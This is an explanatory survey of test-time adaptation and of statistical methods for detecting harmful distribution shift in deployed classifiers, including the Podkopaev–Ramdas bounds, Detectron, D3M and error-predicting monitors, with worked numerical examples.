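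A stream sorted by class disrupts both normalisation and entropy minimisation. Suppose a muzzle signal averages 3 for dogs and −1 for the other three animals, so its mean over equal numbers of each is 0. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 3, and normalisation subtracts it, removing the feature that distinguished the dogs. Entropy minimisation may then favour whichever class the network currently predicts most. A term that rewards predicting all classes equally often, such as the third term in UniEnt, can stop the network from assigning every input to one class, but in a batch of only dogs it also pushes the network to label some of them as cats.

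*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) studied small batches, mixed styles and uneven classes, and identified batch normalisation as a major obstacle to stability. Networks that normalise each picture separately were more stable but still failed in many cases. But *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) found that uneven classes can help methods that adapt only the final classifier, because a batch with fewer classes has fewer to confuse.

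Adapting to one picture at a time remains difficult. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on foggy ImageNet pictures, while its own method, OriTTA, never did. OriTTA fixes a target direction for each class before adaptation begins and keeps one picture per predicted class in memory. It resets the adapted network if the network starts to misclassify these pictures in a way that suggests collapse. At batch size one, OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, protocol and stream order.

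### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP face the same problem. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that when such a model updated itself on an unfiltered stream, the harm from unknown classes outweighed the benefit from known ones. *CLIPTTA* (2025) updates the model but adds a form of outlier exposure for unknown classes. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (2026) avoids gradient updates because training during use can produce overconfident mistakes. It instead estimates bell curves for the features of each class.

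The 2025 study on noisy adaptation freezes the model and trains a separate detector, AdaND, on its outputs. The detector's mistakes therefore can't change how the model classifies later pictures, but the detector can still wrongly reject familiar ones. This is a particular risk when the stream has no unknown classes, because a detector built to separate two groups may put some known pictures in the unknown group. AdaND adds artificial noise to the stream during adaptation so the detector always has some unfamiliar inputs to learn from.

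## Can a harmful shift be recognised without labels?

Adaptation can repair a classifier or damage it, so its operator needs to know whether its accuracy has fallen. The operator can't tell this by comparing new inputs with old ones, because a tiny change in the inputs can cause many mistakes and a large one can cause none.

Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats with a single measurement of the muzzle. Every animal that measures above 0 is a dog, but the classifier has learned a threshold of 0.2. The table shows two changes to the pictures.

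| | Cats (50%) | Most dogs (40%) | Flat-faced dogs (10%) | Average change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | −2 | 2 | 0.3 | – | 100% |
| New lens | −5 | 5 | 3.3 | 3 | 100% |
| New camera angle | −2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 90% |

The new lens changes the measurements 150 times as much as the new angle does, but only the new angle causes errors, because it moves the flat-faced dogs across the learned threshold.

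Real networks can stay accurate on unfamiliar data and lose accuracy on data that look familiar. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 20. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures that looks very similar, and its accuracy fell from 87 to 77 per cent.

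Early tests looked for any change in the data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser and colleagues) compared methods that reduce each picture to a few numbers, then check whether the old and new numbers follow the same distribution. The classifier's own class probabilities worked well. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, about 200 pictures were enough to detect several artificial shifts, such as crops and rotations. But such a test can flag the new lens as easily as the new angle.

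### An alarm that uses some labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the error rate itself has risen by more than their tolerance ε, using labels that arrive after the classifier has given its answers. Since nobody knows the true error rates, the test works with bounds:

1. Before deployment, it uses a labelled sample to compute an upper bound U on the original error rate.
2. In use, it updates a lower bound L on the current error rate after each newly labelled picture.
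3. It raises an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

If the true rise is within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only when at least one bound is wrong. The user therefore chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability δ and divides it between the two bounds as δ_S and δ_T.

The lower bound has to hold at every moment, however long the monitoring lasts. Ordinary confidence bounds hold for a sample size fixed in advance, so checking them after every picture makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary bound that should be wrong 10 per cent of the time. When they recomputed it as the data arrived, the probability that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10 per cent.

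The simplest bounds they describe are

U = e_S + √(log(1/δ_S)/(2n))

L = e_T − (log(1/δ_T) + ⅛·Σλ_i²)/Σλ_i, where λ_i = min(1, √(8·log(1/δ_T)/(i·log(i+1)))).

Here e_S is the share of errors among the n pictures labelled before deployment. The current error rate, e_T, is a weighted average that gives the i-th new picture weight λ_i, so earlier pictures count a little more.

Suppose the animal classifier got 80 of 1,000 pictures wrong before deployment. With δ at 5 per cent, divided equally, U is 8 + 4.3 = 12.3 per cent. A tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the alarm line at 17.3 per cent. The classifier is then used at a foggy site, where it gets a quarter of the pictures wrong, with the errors spread evenly over time.

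| Newly labelled pictures | Error rate in use | Lower bound L | Alarm line | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 13.5% | 17.3% | No |
| 500 | 25% | 17.0% | 17.3% | No |
| 600 | 25% | 17.5% | 17.3% | Yes |

The alarm comes after about 550 labels. At 500 labels, the lower bound is 8 points below the observed rate. A bound designed for a single check at that point would be only 6.1 points below it. The extra 1.9 points are needed to allow continuous checking.

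A smaller rise might never be detected. If the error rate in fog were 14 per cent, the shift would be harmful, because the rise of 6 points exceeds the tolerance. But L would settle near 14 per cent and never reach 17.3. More labels from the foggy site wouldn't help, because they wouldn't reduce the 4.3-point margin in U. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 18,400 labelled pictures from before deployment. Tighter bounds that use a low variance in the errors also help. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such bounds reduced the margin to about 2.5 points with 1,000 examples.

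When conditions vary over time, the test tracks the average error since deployment, so it is also slow to detect a late shift. If the classifier has an error rate of 8 per cent on its first 10,000 pictures and 25 per cent afterwards, the average doesn't pass 13 per cent until about 4,200 pictures after the change, even if every picture has a label. One remedy is to start a new test at every picture and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee is then much weaker, because the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ. That is 20 pictures if δ is 5 per cent, so the user has to choose a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses another method and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

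Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on altered handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the alterations they show, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. The result held for all five networks they trained. They also monitored a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with three levels of fog. This classifier gives a set of possible classes, and they counted an error when the set left out the right one. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. All these pictures are benign data, so knowing that data are benign isn't enough to predict whether the test will raise an alarm.

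With malign data, the result depends on what the operator counts as an error. If a tenth of the new pictures show foxes and the classifier can't abstain, its overall error rate rises from 8 to 17.2 per cent, even though its error rate on the known animals may not have changed.

The guarantee on false alarms requires few assumptions about the data, but the method still needs labels, and a lender, for example, learns whether a borrower repaid only months or years later. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the same kind of guarantee and aims to shorten the average time to detection.

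### Classifiers that try to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, needs no labels for the new pictures. It relies on the idea that many classifiers can fit the same training data. In the muzzle example, thresholds of 0 and 0.2 both classify every training picture correctly. They agree that an animal that measures 5 is a dog, but disagree about a flat-faced dog that measures 0.1. Disagreement among classifiers that fit the training data equally well reveals pictures for which those data don't determine the answer.

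Detectron looks for such disagreement deliberately:

1. It copies the deployed classifier and continues training the copy on the original labelled data. At the same time, it trains the copy to contradict the deployed classifier on the new sample.
2. It stops training if the copy's accuracy on held-out original data falls by more than 5 points.
3. It removes the new pictures on which the two disagree and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in all. The disagreement rate is the share of the new sample that it has removed.
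4. It repeats the whole procedure 100 times on samples of the same size from the original distribution.
5. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new sample is above the 95th percentile of those 100 rates.

The fourth step can take place before deployment. It is necessary because a large network can learn to disagree with the original on any picture, including familiar ones. If training goes on too long, the disagreement rate approaches 100 per cent for both samples, and the test cannot distinguish them. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the copies disagree with the original on about half of the familiar pictures.

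For N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement on a picture x is

−(1/(N − 1))·Σ log p_c, summed over every class c except the deployed classifier's answer.

Suppose the deployed classifier labels an animal a dog. A copy's loss is 2.30 if it gives "dog" 70 per cent and the other three classes 10 per cent each, but falls to 1.20 if it gives "dog" 10 per cent and the others 30 per cent each. Training multiplies this loss by 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the new sample. Ginsberg and colleagues use a counting argument to show that disagreeing on all m pictures is then worth less than classifying one more training picture correctly, so the copies should disagree only where the training data allow it.

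A second version averages the probabilities from the deployed classifier and its copies, calculates the entropy of the average for each picture, and compares the entropies of old and new pictures. The table gives the percentage of 100 samples in which this version detected a shift. It also gives results for the older test on class probabilities and for an ordinary ensemble, which measures entropy over several separately trained networks that were not trained to disagree. All three had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent on unshifted data.

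| New data | Sample size | Class probabilities | Ordinary ensemble | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| | 20 | 5 | 52 | 56 |
| | 50 | 12 | 68 | 92 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 10 | 16 | 14 | 97 |
| | 20 | 38 | 26 | 100 |
| | 50 | 87 | 82 | 100 |
| Heart patients in other places | 10 | 13 | 13 | 45 |
| | 20 | 22 | 32 | 88 |
| | 50 | 46 | 64 | 100 |

Detectron nearly always detected the shift from ten tissue images. On CIFAR-10.1, its lead over the ordinary ensemble was within the margin of error at 10 and 20 images and became clear only at 50. In the heart test, Detectron used decision trees while the other two methods used small neural networks, so the type of model may explain part of the difference in results.

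All three shifts were harmful. Accuracy fell from 93 to 81 per cent on the tissue images, and the decision trees' AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on the heart patients. The experiments show that Detectron detects harmful shifts from small samples, but they don't measure how often it raises an alarm about a harmless shift. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies only when the data haven't shifted at all.

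In the muzzle example, a harmless shift could trigger the alarm. If the deployed classifier had learned a threshold of 0 instead of 0.2, it would label every flat-faced dog correctly after the change of angle. A copy could still disagree by adopting a threshold of 0.2, so the alarm could sound although accuracy hadn't fallen. This is consistent with Ginsberg and colleagues' formal definition, under which a shift is harmful when good classifiers disagree more on the new data, whether or not the deployed one is wrong. They warn that this sensitivity could keep a useful model out of a new hospital, leaving the patients there with worse care.

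Detectron can also miss harm if the classifier is too simple. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the deployed classifier and its copies can only separate the classes with a straight line. The training data may constrain that line so tightly that every copy makes the same mistakes on the new pictures.

### Disagreement without retraining

Detectron needs the original training data and several rounds of training for every new sample. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that needs neither. The model's last layer produces a bell curve for each class score instead of a single number, so the system can draw many slightly different predictions for the same picture.

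To calibrate D3M, the developer takes a batch of m held-out pictures from the original distribution and draws K alternative sets of answers for it. The statistic is the largest disagreement with the classifier's main answers:

φ = max over k of (1/m)·(number of pictures whose k-th answer differs from the main one).

Repeating this for many batches shows which values of φ are normal. Suppose φ is below 16 per cent for 95 per cent of batches of 50 pictures. If a set of answers for a new batch differs on 11 pictures, φ is 22 per cent and D3M raises an alarm. The check takes one pass through the network and some random draws, so it could run on a small device that doesn't store any patient records.

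The method that needs less computation also produces less variety. Only the last layer varies, so most of the drawn scores favour the same class. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjust how spread out the probabilities are and draw each answer at random from them. If "dog" has a probability of 70 per cent after this adjustment, about 30 per cent of the draws will give a different class. This makes D3M's statistic depend heavily on the classifier's confidence, and a batch of confident mistakes may produce no alarm.

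Nguyen and colleagues did include harmless shifts, which leave performance intact, when they tested D3M. They used the same three collections as Detectron, and hospital records for predicting whether a patient would die within 14 days. They report that D3M raised few false alarms on harmless shifts and detected harmful ones at rates competitive with standard methods. They also prove that D3M can tell the two apart, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

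In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) avoid repeated training in another way, by training a model that generates the parameters of neural networks. They report that it detected harmful covariate shift better than the closest comparable method.

False alarms also accumulate when the operator regularly tests separate batches. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate per batch, weekly tests on unchanged data have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the results are independent. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent over the whole period of monitoring.

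### Predicting the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) keeps that kind of guarantee but replaces the missing labels with a second model, which predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. Predicting the error may be easier than predicting the right answer, since the second model only needs to recognise the groups of inputs on which the first model does badly.

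Its predictions can still be poor, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to rank inputs. On labelled data from before deployment, they choose one threshold for what counts as a high error and another for flagging an input. They look for the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags to at most a fifth of all flags. In use, the system counts the flagged inputs and relies on the fact that

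share of high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

The share of inputs flagged by mistake is unknown without labels, so the method assumes that it is no larger than before deployment. Suppose the system originally flagged 10 per cent of inputs, 8 per cent correctly and 2 per cent by mistake. If it now flags 18 per cent, the method assumes that at most 2 per cent are flagged by mistake, so at least 16 per cent have high errors, twice the original 8 per cent. The actual test adds margins for chance to these figures.

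The assumption can fail with benign data. If the second model finds night-time photographs difficult but the classifier handles them well, the extra 8 per cent could all be false flags. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic settings.

They compared this approach with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. In thousands of artificial shifts on four collections of tabular data, the method based on flags detected 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. However, each method was scored against its own list of harmful shifts, produced by a version of that method with access to the true errors, so the two detection rates refer to different sets of shifts.

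Amoukou and colleagues ran a harder test on American census data. They trained a model in each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The method based on flags detected 48 per cent of harmful shifts, and 2 per cent of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1 per cent of harmful shifts. An operator could take an alarm from the flag-based method seriously but couldn't conclude from the lack of one that no harmful shift had occurred. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, though, because the test counted any rise in error as harmful.

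The second model also has to learn from labelled examples of the first one's mistakes. In a test on celebrity photographs, the classifier did badly on blond men, and the harmful shift was to show it more of them. Amoukou and colleagues had split the collection at random before creating the shift, so the second model's training data would have included blond men, though in a smaller proportion than the later pictures. If a shift brings in sketches and the labelled data contain none, the second model has no mistakes on sketches to learn from.

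### What the tests must assume

Without labels, every test needs an assumption that connects the inputs to the errors. Ginsberg and colleagues assume a covariate shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and state that no other type can be identified without labels in ordinary use. But *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that other shifts become detectable when the operator can make further assumptions. For example, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the class frequencies change and that each class looks the same as before. A rise in pneumonia during an epidemic would then show up as more X-rays that look like pneumonia. If a new strain also changed how pneumonia looks, the assumption would be false.

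None of these tests can detect a change in the labelling rule if the inputs stay the same, because unlabelled pictures carry no information about the rule. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier with an 8 per cent error rate to pick out X-rays that need a follow-up. The hospital has been following up any nodule larger than 8 millimetres, and new guidelines lower the threshold to 6. In a fifth of the X-rays, the largest nodule is between 6 and 8 millimetres, and the classifier had correctly marked all of these X-rays as needing no follow-up. Those answers are now wrong, so the error rate rises to 28 per cent.

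The patients and the scanner are the same, so the distributions of the class probabilities, disagreement rates and predicted errors do not change. Detectron would raise an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, as it does when nothing has changed. With the bounds from the foggy example, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would raise an alarm after about 240 X-rays labelled under the new guidelines.
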